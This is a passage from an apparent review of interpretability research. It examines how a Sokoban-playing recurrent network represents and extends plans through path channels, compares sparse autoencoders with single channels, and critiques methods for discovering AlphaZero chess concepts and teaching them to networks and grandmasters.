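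Bush and colleagues edited their own ResNet, which had 24 blocks of layers. The box plan became clearer up to about the tenth block and the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, so the network may have planned the box moves before the agent's path. Edits worked very well in the first block, where the plan was harder to read than in later blocks.

Results from a small version of Pac-Man were less clear. Probes found little sign of the agent-direction concept that had worked in Sokoban, but did better with a version of the concept limited to the next 16 steps. Ghosts chase the agent in Pac-Man, so a long plan may soon be out of date. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. A researcher can't assume that a concept from one game will describe planning in another, even for the same network design.

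### A simple readout on larger levels

The DRC's convolutional core can process a board of any size, but the network's dense final stage has a separate weight for every square of a 10×10 board and can't accept a larger one. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes. In the last layer, every square carries information about the agent's next move, so a linear probe at each square can score up, down, left and right. For each direction, the new readout combines the average score, the highest score and the share of positive scores, using three learned weights plus an offset for each of the four directions. The researchers fitted these seven numbers on 3,000 levels to reproduce the original stage's choices. The probes and readout together have at most a few hundred weights, compared with about 820,000 in the original stage.

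It agreed with the original on 83% of moves in training and 77.9% on medium levels. If every disagreement were fatal, it would survive 30 moves on medium levels less than once in a thousand attempts. Many disagreements must therefore be harmless, for example because two routes are equally good or because the core adjusts its plan after an odd step.

The researchers then ran the core with its new readout on levels from public collections, many of them with more than four boxes:

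| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than 10×10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest solved levels had three to four times the area of the training boards, and one of them needed 128 thinking steps. On a series of zigzag corridors, the agent solved every size up to 15×15 but none from 16×16 upwards, however long it had to think. Long plans seem to break down in the core, so a better readout would not fix them.

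This is a real but modest case of transfer. It shows that the network's choice is available in a simple form before the dense stage, and that this form can be read the same way on boards the network has never seen. But the core, with roughly 460,000 weights, still does the planning and has to run on every move. The readout also uses only the next move, the end product of the plan, so the experiment doesn't test whether the box arrows would be useful to another system.

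To measure how much of the network's skill the box plan captures, a researcher could give only the box-direction arrows to a short program that knows the rules of Sokoban, then compare its success rate with that of the same program without the arrows. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, box directions leave out the order in which to move the boxes and the agent's path from one box to the next, so the program would have to work these out itself.

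## Sparse autoencoders against single channels in Sokoban networks

To find the arrows described in the previous section, researchers had to guess they existed, label every square and train a probe to predict the labels from the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it might find the same arrows without the guess, or find something nobody had thought to look for. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained an SAE on the activations of their Sokoban network, the DRC. It produced readable features, but each one already appeared in a single channel of the network, usually in a cleaner form.

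### Seven readable features

Each TopK SAE took as input the 32 numbers that one layer stores at one square. The researchers tried 4, 8, 12 and 16 active features, with dictionaries 16, 32 or 64 times as large as the input (512, 1,024 or 2,048 features). They looked for SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance, inspected the features by eye, and chose an SAE for the last layer with 8 active features. Its seven readable features are all numbered below 512, so it probably had the smallest dictionary.

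Four of the seven fire when the agent is about to move in a particular direction. After finding them, the researchers noticed that the last layer also has one channel for each direction. They scored both against the agent's actual next move, along with a linear probe that could combine all the channels:

| Next move | F1, SAE feature | F1, single channel | F1, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 84.1 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
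| Down | 87.6 | 88.8 | 91.9 |
| Left | 76.2 | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| Right | 85.8 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

The SAE features score 5.9 points lower than the single channels on average. The probe beats the single channels by less than 1 point, so there was little to gain from combining channels.

The other three features mark targets, unsolved targets and boxes, and solved targets. The SAE and the channels have similar F1 scores on these, at 98.0 and 97.8 respectively for targets, 90.7 and 92.8 for unsolved targets and boxes, and 91.6 and 93.0 for solved targets. A single channel covers both of the last two concepts, with positive values for unsolved squares and negative values for solved ones. An SAE needs two features for this because its feature activations can't be negative.

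### Why the SAE scored lower

The SAE features do worse than the channels on the next move entirely because of lower recall. Averaged over the four directions, precision is about 96% for the SAE features and 94% for the channels, while recall is 74% and 85%, respectively. The difference is most extreme for "left". For every 100 true cases, the SAE feature detects 63 and gives about 3 false positives, while the channel detects 85 and gives about 14.

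A stricter cut-off would produce the same pattern, since it removes both false alarms and true detections. If that is the cause, a better cut-off would narrow the gap. The limit of 8 active features could also be responsible, since a "left" feature may drop out wherever the square has many other properties. Or the SAE may have split "left" into several features, such as "left, at a wall" and "left, on open floor", so no single feature detects every case. Scoring groups of features together would help tell these explanations apart.

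Eight features is also a lot for a space of 32 numbers, as the earlier count of bits showed. Using that many can be worthwhile when neurons mix concepts, but the four next-move channels were hardly mixed even without the autoencoder.

The SAE could have detected "left" as well as the single channel did, because a dictionary entry can point along one channel. But the training loss doesn't favor such entries, since it only measures how well the features reconstruct all 32 numbers together.

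The comparison is less certain because the researchers made their selections by eye. They didn't search for the SAE with the best F1, so another SAE might have done better. But they had hundreds of SAE features to pick from and only 32 channels, which gave the SAE more chances to produce a good match.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that SAEs "actually worsened interpretability" for these features. The scores support this, although the researchers found the channels through the SAE. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers the agent's next move and some fixed features of the board, but not the box arrows, which are the best candidates for decision concepts in this network.

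### A label for every channel

If single channels are readable, a researcher can inspect all of them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this for the same network, which has 96 channels (32 in each of three layers), in *Interpreting learned search*, revised in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They also tried SAEs again and list them among the methods that did not work well, along with pruning the network and searching for circuits automatically, but give no scores.

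Their labels fall into seven groups:

| Group | What the channels mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next move, local | The agent's next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next move, board-wide | The agent's next move, at every square | 4 |
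| Objects | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels, which together hold the plan. The researchers had found the four board-wide channels in 2024 through the SAE.

Most channels are shifted by a square or two from the part of the board they describe, so the researchers tested shifts of up to two squares in each direction and kept the best fit. Some have the opposite sign, so that a strongly negative value means "a box will go down from here". A channel's label can also depend on the pass, since the channel that holds the next move "left" on the last pass of each step also helps to locate the agent on the first.

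To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from 5 facts about the current board and 12 about future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% when they used only the current board. For the agent channels, the figures were 51% and 13%. Adding the future moves made little difference for the object channels (77% against 71%), as one would expect. For the channels with no label, it raised the correlation from 16% to 40%, so at least some of them seem to carry information about the plan too.

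### Two moves for one square

A single arrow per square is not enough when two boxes must cross the same square, the first going right and the second down. The network handles this with separate channels for different time ranges. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term.

The researchers compared squares where the move later happens with squares where it doesn't, to measure how well each channel separates them. For moves over the next 10 steps, short-term box channels have higher activation on the square where the move happens in more than 95% of comparisons. Long-term channels come close to that figure for later moves.

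In the crossing example, a long-term channel holds "down" while a short-term one holds "right". The "right" activation suppresses the short-term "down" channel, so the later plan can't interfere with the next push. Once the first box has moved, "right" switches off, which ends the suppression and lets "down" pass from the long-term channel into the short-term "down" channel. A probe with one label per square describes only one of these two moves.

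### Editing and resetting the channels

To test whether the network uses the channels, the researchers edited them on 10,000 moves to make the agent do something else. As in the best-case scores of the 2024 probes, an edit succeeded if any alternative worked:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, board-wide | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, local | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
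| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction, with a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent direction, with a probe | 20.7% |

The scores for the next-move channels are unsurprising, because the final stage of the network reads the move from them. The box channels score only 3.8 points higher than the probe, and each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points. The agent channels beat the probe by a large margin but still fail about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute these failures to the test moves on which the agent was pushing a box.

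So the box channels count as decision concepts. The researchers didn't need a probe to find them, but they had to look at all 96 channels.

They then tested which channels carry the plan from one step to the next. For a chosen group of channels, they replaced the stored activations with those the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank memory. The group can still respond to what is on the board, but loses anything it had built up over earlier steps. The solve rates on medium levels fell as follows:

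| Channels without memory | Fall in solve rate | Approximate solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% | 45% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% |

These falls are relative to the intact network's solve rate of 76.6% on medium levels, not percentage points. In another test in the same study, a fall of 100% means the network solved no levels. The last column applies the falls to the 76.6%.

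The middle row controls for the number of channels. The same number of other channels matters far less, so the large effect of the path channels isn't due only to their number. The row also suggests that the path channels aren't copies of one another. If they were, the remaining 22 should have made up for most of the loss, but removing the memory of 63% of the path channels did 72% of the damage.

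This experiment tests only the channels' importance for memory. Resetting the next-move channels does little harm because the network recalculates them at every step, but the agent could not act without them. The experiment still comes close to testing whether a group of components suffices, since the network keeps about 90% of its solve rate when only the path channels retain memory.

### How the network builds a path

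The researchers next looked at the kernels, small grids of weights that determine how each channel at one square affects the channels at neighbouring squares. The same kernel applies at every square, so a rule such as "copy this arrow one square to the right" needs only one set of weights.

In a corridor of seven squares with a box on square 2 and a target on square 7, the correct plan has a "right" arrow on squares 2 to 6. The network starts building this plan from both ends. The layers that process the image are linear, so the researchers could multiply their weights with those of the next stage to get one 9×9 filter for each channel. The filter for the "right" channel activates it at and just beyond the box, say on squares 2 and 3, and just before the target, say on squares 5 and 6.

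Plan extension kernels then fill the gap. One copies a "right" arrow one square to the right, which extends the path from the box, and another copies it one square to the left, which extends the path from the target. The two extensions meet at square 4, which completes the path. If a wall blocks the way, other kernels pass the activation from "right" to "down" or "up", so the path turns. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

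On their own, the same kernels would extend the arrows too far, onto the target at square 7 and behind the box onto square 1. Negative contributions from the image and from the channels that mark targets cancel this excess. Walls have a similar effect. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this mechanism to a classical planner's transition model, which specifies what states can follow each state. The comparison is reasonable, but the kernels only encode how a path may continue from one square to the next. The network handles each box's path separately and has no single representation of the whole board after a push.

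### Backing out of a dead end

A path can follow these rules and still reach a dead end. The researchers traced one case on a 20×20 level, where the chain of arrows growing backward from the target reaches a junction. The chain continues straight because the weights for going straight are larger, then meets a wall, turns, and meets a second wall. There, the channel's activation becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels spread this negative value back along the path, just as they spread positive values, and the arrows weaken until the network switches to the other branch at the junction and finds the correct route.

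When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network never backtracked and instead planned a path straight through the wall.

They repeated this edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where an arrow had lost more than half its strength in one step just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing the neighbour to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as avoiding pushes that would trap a box. Because they selected cases that already fitted the pattern, these percentages don't show what share of all abandoned paths the mechanism explains.

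### Which path wins

Two routes may both be valid, such as down then right or right then down. At the box's square, the short-term "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other, so a small lead grows until only one is left. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and set the weights between the two channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. Long-term channels do not compete in this way, which is why they can hold a plan for later.

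Taufeeque and colleagues describe the strength of a path channel as an analogue of a value function, since it determines which path survives and carries evidence for or against the path along its length. This is a looser sense of value than predicted reward. They gave the network two half-finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter one when the longer route was three squares short and the shorter was two. It therefore does not always choose the route with the higher reward, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for every extra step. Normally a short route wins because it takes fewer copies to complete.

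To turn the winning box path into a move, the network copies each box arrow into an agent channel, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. The agent channels extend their own path from the agent to the box in the same way. Other channels isolate the arrow at the agent's current square, and a pooling step copies it across the board, where the final stage reads it.

### Why long paths fade

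The network solved the zigzag levels described in the previous section only up to 15×15. This limit may come from the kernels, which make each copy of an arrow slightly weaker than the one before. On large levels, the path fades out after 10 to 15 squares. Training on 10×10 boards never required a longer path.

As a rough illustration, suppose each copy keeps a fraction *w* of the strength, so that after *n* squares the arrow has strength *w*ⁿ. With *w* = 0.8, that is 0.11 after 10 squares and 0.001 after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises *w* to 0.96, which leaves 0.66 after 10 squares and 0.29 after 30. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises *w* to 1.12, so the arrows grow with every copy until they reach the network's upper limit, and noise grows with them.

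The real network behaves much like this. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update its memory by 1.2, without retraining, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the dead-end level. The original network could solve the dead-end level at 20×20 but not at 30×30. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and other activations changed at random. On much larger levels, paths fade even with the stronger weights.

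This is good evidence for the account of path extension, because the account led to a change that fixed a known failure. But strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than strengthening all the memory kernels, so channels outside the path group seem to help in some way that the account leaves out.

### Readable but not compact

A set of 96 channels is small compared with a typical SAE dictionary, and most of the channels have a role that can be described in one sentence. But they represent the plan inefficiently. The plan takes up 59 of the 96 channels (61%), and the four box directions alone use 20. If the plan only had to record one box direction and one agent direction per square, with "never" as a fifth option for each, about 4.6 bits per square would be enough.

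Some of the extra channels are useful. An arrow can move only one square per convolution, so copies of it in several layers let a path grow by several squares in a single step. Other channels separate near moves from distant ones. Reducing the channels to simple arrows would also lose the strengths that determine which path the network chooses.

The 2024 probes suggest that someone could trim the channels and still recover much of the plan from a few dozen weights, but with a clear loss in F1. Across all three layers, a full box-direction probe has 960 weights (192 inputs for each of five labels) and an F1 of 86.4%. A sparse version with 63 non-zero weights reached 73.1%. For the agent's direction, the full probe reached 72.3%, and a sparse version with 121 non-zero weights reached 61.3%.

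The clean "copy one square along" pattern appears when Taufeeque and colleagues average over many kernels, but they report that most individual kernels don't show it. Another 21 channels, 22% of the total, have no label. The researchers describe these channels in a table as not very useful, but write in the main text that their activations are sometimes important and that the network seems to use them on harder levels. They also can't explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another and back, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which plan it picks.

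### Does the architecture favour single channels?

Directions in activation space generally need not line up with neurons. In the DRC, concepts may line up with single channels because the network's gates multiply each channel by its own number, which controls how much of it passes through. Suppose two channels store "up" as (1, 1) and "left" as (1, −1). A gate that passes the first channel and blocks the second turns "up" into (1, 0), which is half "up" and half "left". If each concept has its own channel, the same gate passes one concept and removes the other. Training should therefore favour separate channels for concepts that the network has to switch on and off independently.

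Pooling also favors representing each move in a single channel. The network spreads the next move to every square by taking the maximum of each channel over the board, and this works cleanly only if each move has a channel to itself.

Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment about scrambling a layer doesn't apply across such gates, because the gates act on each channel separately. The layers that process the image have no non-linear step, so it does apply there, and the researchers had to combine several sets of those layers' weights before they could interpret any of them.

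Sokoban may also involve few enough concepts that they don't need to share channels. The network has 96 channels and only a handful of directions and time ranges to represent, so it can use several channels for each. But the 29 combined channels show that the architecture doesn't enforce separation. Measuring how much the gates matter would require an experiment that changed only the gates. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer or a ResNet might learn a different algorithm. In those networks, or in planners that track many more concepts, single channels may well be a poor guide to what the network represents, and an SAE may do better.

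The detailed account of the kernels comes from one trained network. For the 2026 revision, the researchers also automatically labelled the channels of four networks trained from different random seeds. These labels can be used to check whether path channels appear again, but that is not the same as tracing the algorithm through the other networks' weights.

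## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to other networks and to grandmasters

Chess needs many more concepts than Sokoban, where people can name most of the few required, and AlphaZero may use some that nobody has named. McGrath and colleagues started with familiar concepts. They trained sparse linear probes on positions from human games to predict 116 concepts that they coded themselves, along with parts of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Many concepts became much easier for the probes to predict about 32,000 steps into a training run of a million, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Accuracy usually rose over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off or fell, so the later layers do something that the human concepts don't describe, perhaps choosing the move. McGrath and colleagues also point out that the probes show only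 correlation.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They then tried to teach these concepts, first to a weaker version of AlphaZero and then to four grandmasters. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

### Labels from the search tree

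A probe needs labelled examples, but people can't label positions for a concept they don't know, so Schut and colleagues took their labels from AlphaZero's search. From each position, the search chooses one line, a sequence of moves by both sides. Its tree also contains worse lines, which have a lower estimated value or fewer visits. The researchers assume that a concept explains the choice and has a direction in activation space. The concept should then be stronger along the chosen line than along a worse one.

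Let *z*⁺ₜ be a layer's activations at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ its activations at the same step of a worse line. The concept vector *v* is the solution to

minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t* ≤ *T*

where ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and *T* is the length of the line. Each concept has its own problem of this kind. A plan can also be good because of something it avoids, such as losing a piece, and for those concepts the inequality points the other way. The researchers skip pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

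Many meaningless vectors can satisfy the inequalities from a single worse line. The method therefore adds worse lines that branch off from the preferred one later, after one step, after two, and so on, up to five steps before its end. Each added line gives more inequalities that *v* has to satisfy.

Setting *v* to zero solves the problem as written, because both sides of each inequality become zero and no vector has a smaller norm. This solution is useless, so a working version needs a margin, such as requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 higher.

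### A small worked case

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the lines are two steps long:

| Step | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

With a margin of 1, the dot product of *v* and each difference must be at least 1. Neuron 1 is higher by 2 at both steps, so *v* = (0.5, 0, 0) meets both constraints with an L1 norm of 0.5. The vector (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also meets them, but its L1 norm is 1. Minimising the ordinary length of *v* instead of the L1 norm would give about (0.48, 0.05, 0.10), which uses all three neurons.

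If we add a second worse line that shares the first step with the preferred line and then reaches (4, 1, 0), the difference at step 2 is (0, −1, 2). The margin can apply only after two lines diverge, because their positions are identical before that. The simpler concept, neuron 1 alone, fitted the first pair by luck. It does not separate the preferred line from this new one, so the best answer becomes *v* = (0.5, 0, 0.5).

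At full scale, a vector is much more likely to fit the constraints by luck. The main layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons, while one search tree might supply only a few dozen constraints, so some *v* will almost always work. In problems of this kind, at least one best solution has no more non-zero entries than there are constraints, so 40 constraints never require more than 40 neurons. A sparse vector must therefore separate lines in other positions, not just the one it came from, to count as evidence of a concept.

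### Few neurons, not few concepts

Schut and colleagues' sparsity limits how many neurons each concept involves, whereas an SAE's limits how many features are active on one input. Any number of their concepts may apply to the same position, and an SAE feature's direction may involve every neuron in the layer. Schut and colleagues also don't train a dictionary to reconstruct activations, so they have no L0 or explained variance to report. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) also looks for concepts that involve few neurons. It applies an L1 penalty to find a small set of neurons in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that distinguishes positions with a human concept from positions without it. Contrastive SAEs build a sparse dictionary from the same kind of pairs of lines that Schut and colleagues use.

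Schut and colleagues consider a concept minimal, with irrelevant information removed, when its vector has a small norm. Whether a small norm achieves this depends on what the neurons represent. If each neuron mixes several concepts, a vector with three non-zero entries can respond to a dozen different things, and isolating one concept may take hundreds of neurons. Single channels happened to be good units in the Sokoban network, but nobody has shown the same for the late layers of AlphaZero.

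### Teaching an earlier checkpoint

To test whether a vector *v* applies beyond its original position, the researchers run AlphaZero's search on other positions. They keep the positions where *v* again scores the preferred line at least as high as the worse one at every step, and call them prototypes of the concept.

Some positions would qualify as prototypes even for a meaningless vector. If each step were an independent coin toss, a line of ten steps would pass once in 1,024 attempts, or nearly a thousand times in a million positions. The true rate is probably higher because successive positions share most of their pieces. The condition as printed also accepts ties, so a position would pass if the few neurons in *v* were inactive along both lines. Finding prototypes is therefore weak evidence that a vector is meaningful, and most of the evidence has to come from what a student learns from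 them.

The student must know how to play chess but not know the concept. Schut and colleagues use earlier checkpoints of AlphaZero and measure how often a checkpoint's most probable move is the same as the finished network's:

overlap = share of test prototypes where argmax πₛ(*x*) = argmax πₜ(*x*)

πₛ and πₜ are the student's and teacher's move probabilities without search. For each concept, the student is the latest checkpoint whose overlap is below 0.2, so it agrees with the teacher on fewer than one in five prototypes.

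The researchers then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and train the student to minimise

loss = Σ KL(πₜ(*x*), πₛ(*x*))

over the training positions. This is the KL divergence described earlier, so the student learns the teacher's probability for every legal move, and not only which move is best. Afterwards they measure the overlap again on the test prototypes, which the student has not seen. Memorising the training positions would not help it there.

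Almost any lesson from a much stronger player should improve a weak one. As a control, Schut and colleagues therefore trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the teacher's moves. They chose these games because AlphaZero's play is of higher quality than human play and closer to what the network normally trains on. They tested both students on prototypes of the concept and on random positions.

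The student trained on prototypes improved faster on new prototypes than the one trained on random positions, so what it learned carried over to positions it hadn't seen. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level on the concept that had taken ordinary self-play 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations.

The evidence that the student learned one particular concept is weaker. The student trained on prototypes also improved more on *random* positions than the student trained on random positions did. If a prototype taught only its own concept, training on random positions should prepare a student at least as well for a test on random positions. The prototypes may be more instructive in general, for example because they come from positions where the preferred line is clearly better than the alternatives. A sharper control would be to select positions with a random vector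 of equal sparsity and put them through the same steps. Schut and colleagues state that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but the curves in the journal version compare prototypes only with random positions. Another useful control would be to train the student on one concept and test it on a different one.

The student in these curves was also a weak player, AlphaZero after 16,000 training iterations. In McGrath and colleagues' training run, the checkpoint at 16,000 steps lost all 100 games against the one at 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who studied those games, found that the earlier version had only a crude understanding of what the pieces are worth. If the two training runs are comparable, this student still had to learn the basics, and almost any well-chosen set of positions might have taught it some of them.

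### What the filters removed

The teachability test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The journal version attributes this to the rule for choosing the student, which requires a checkpoint that agrees with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Some of the rejected vectors may therefore describe good concepts that AlphaZero learned so early that no checkpoint qualified as a student, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of vectors that were meaningless.

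The researchers had already aimed for late concepts when they chose their positions. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart on the Elo scale (the standard rating system in chess), disagree about the best move. The stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so the two are close in strength and both are far stronger than the student.

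A concept that AlphaZero learned late may still be familiar to people. To look for new ones, Schut and colleagues compared the activations that AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games produce in the same network. They counted the independent directions in each set, which is the rank of the matrix of activations:

| Where | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
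| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, so the researchers concentrated their search for concepts on those layers. They treat the number of directions, or rank, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. They argue that more varied positions can't explain the difference, because the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

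This is only weak evidence of superhuman knowledge. AlphaZero's network trained on its own games, so it may well distinguish more finely among positions like the ones in those games, whether or not people would understand the distinctions. Rank also counts a direction with almost no variance the same as one with high variance.

The novelty test then scores each concept separately. From each set of games, the researchers calculate a list of perpendicular directions, using a singular value decomposition. They try to rebuild *v* from the first *k* human directions and from the first *k* AlphaZero directions:

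novelty = (squared error with human directions) − (squared error with AlphaZero directions)

For example, let *v* = (1, 0), with one human direction (0.6, 0.8) and one AlphaZero direction (0.8, 0.6). The human direction leaves a squared error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and the AlphaZero direction leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A concept passes only if its novelty score is positive at every value of *k* tested.

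The novelty test removed a further 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates. The test is biased toward rating concepts as novel, because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games and would tend to fit directions from those games better than directions from human games. Even so, more than a quarter failed. The test also compares AlphaZero's games only with games that people have played, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use would look new as well.

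### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. The four participants were former and current world champions, in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts and was given four puzzles per concept in each phase. No two players had the same set. Each puzzle is a prototype, and its solution is the move AlphaZero selects.

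In the first phase, the grandmasters solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. They also asked the players to describe their thinking throughout. According to the 2023 preprint, a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong, which guards against lucky guesses but makes the score partly a matter of judgement.

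All four players did better in the third phase:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

For the fourth player, the journal version gives a gain of 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16 rather than 15. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

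Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average agrees with the table, but the standard error looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero, three at zero and two below. Any such set of numbers has a standard error of at least about 0.3. Unless the researchers calculated theirs differently, the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance. All four players improved, which would happen one time in sixteen if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse.

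A larger problem is that the study reports no control for practice. Nobody studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions between two sets of puzzles, although the researchers made this kind of comparison for the student network. The grandmasters may have learned that the answer is often a quiet move that breaks the usual principles, which would help with every concept in the study without teaching any of them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious moves, so such a hint should affect them less than weaker players. This is fair, but grandmaster 1 went from no correct answers to five, so something in the lesson made a difference even to a player with those habits. The puzzles in the third phase may also have been easier by chance, since random assignment does little to even out difficulty with four puzzles per concept.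 The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. A review on Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, also doubts how much concept learning the scores show.

### What one of the concepts looks like

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 first, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The resulting position differs only in the black pawn on h6, which leaves Black's king slightly weaker. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nominally nine points of material for six. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is not.

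In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a modest queen move to d2. In one continuation, this prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

Both plans are impressive, but Schut and colleagues concede that the exact connection between them is not immediately clear. They suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces, though this would describe a lot of strong chess. To narrow it down, they fitted a graph of relationships between this concept and ones that people have labelled, and found links to the control of space and to recapturing pieces.

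This case barely meets the requirement that a decision concept be a describable property. The 2023 preprint includes an intervention test that amplifies concept vectors inside the network, but the filters that picked the concepts for the grandmasters rely on teachability and novelty. A vector can pass both filters if it merely selects instructive positions.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for concepts that only machines have, and cites this work as a way to discover and teach superhuman chess concepts. The grandmasters, however, received no new word or other label for grouping the puzzles. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which the learner sees a new position and predicts the machine's value for the concept. For AlphaZero, a grandmaster would have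 to pick out the positions to which the concept applies, including some where the best move follows from a different idea. This is harder than finding AlphaZero's move, which a strong player can often do for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### What passed from teacher to student

The concept vector was used to select positions for teaching both the student network and the grandmasters, but neither received the vector itself. The network received its positions with the teacher's probabilities for every move, and the grandmasters received theirs with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred.

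Schut and colleagues nevertheless argue that they transferred a self-contained unit of knowledge. They count a concept as knowledge if someone can use it to solve a task, and as a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who has learned what a beak is can find one on an unfamiliar bird without access to the teacher's brain. On this view, copying the vector is unnecessary. The same vector fits the preferred plan in every prototype, so the prototypes share an idea. A student that learns from some prototypes and then does better on others must have learned that idea, and can use it without further help from the teacher.

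Much of this is convincing. Giving the student the raw vector would have been a poor test anyway, because the vector's coordinates are specific to the teacher's activations. The student also improved on unseen prototypes, which rules out simple copying. Unlike the Sokoban readout, the student runs without the teacher once training is over.

The claim that the concepts are self-contained is harder to accept. The vector may be minimal, but the student is trained on more information than the vector contains. Each training position comes with a full set of move probabilities, which reflect everything the teacher's network has learned that applies to that position, including piece values, king safety and ordinary tactics. A weak student could improve by learning any of these. The better results on random positions suggest that it did learn something more general than the intended concept.

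An earlier checkpoint is also easy to teach, since it may already have learned most of what the concept requires. A network that had a different design, started from different random weights, or was much smaller would be a harder test. The grandmasters are a different kind of learner, but the experiment with them had no control for practice.

The researchers could fairly easily add a missing measurement by solving the same optimisation problem on the student's activations before and after training. If a single short vector separated preferred from worse lines across the unseen prototypes only after training, and a student taught with random positions developed no such vector, that would be direct evidence that the student had acquired the concept. They could then remove the vector and check whether the student loses its gains on the prototypes but keeps its general improvement. Pravetz tries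 a more direct approach in Go by transferring clusters between agents.

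## Look-ahead inside chess networks and language models

The AlphaZero concepts in the previous section came from lines that a search program had already worked out, so they can't show whether the network looks ahead by itself. To test that, researchers switch the search off and look for representations of future moves in the network's activations. They have found these in Leela's policy network, and have found representations of upcoming words in language models that write rhyming verse. It is less clear whether a few sparse features can isolate these future moves and words.

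### A future move on its own square

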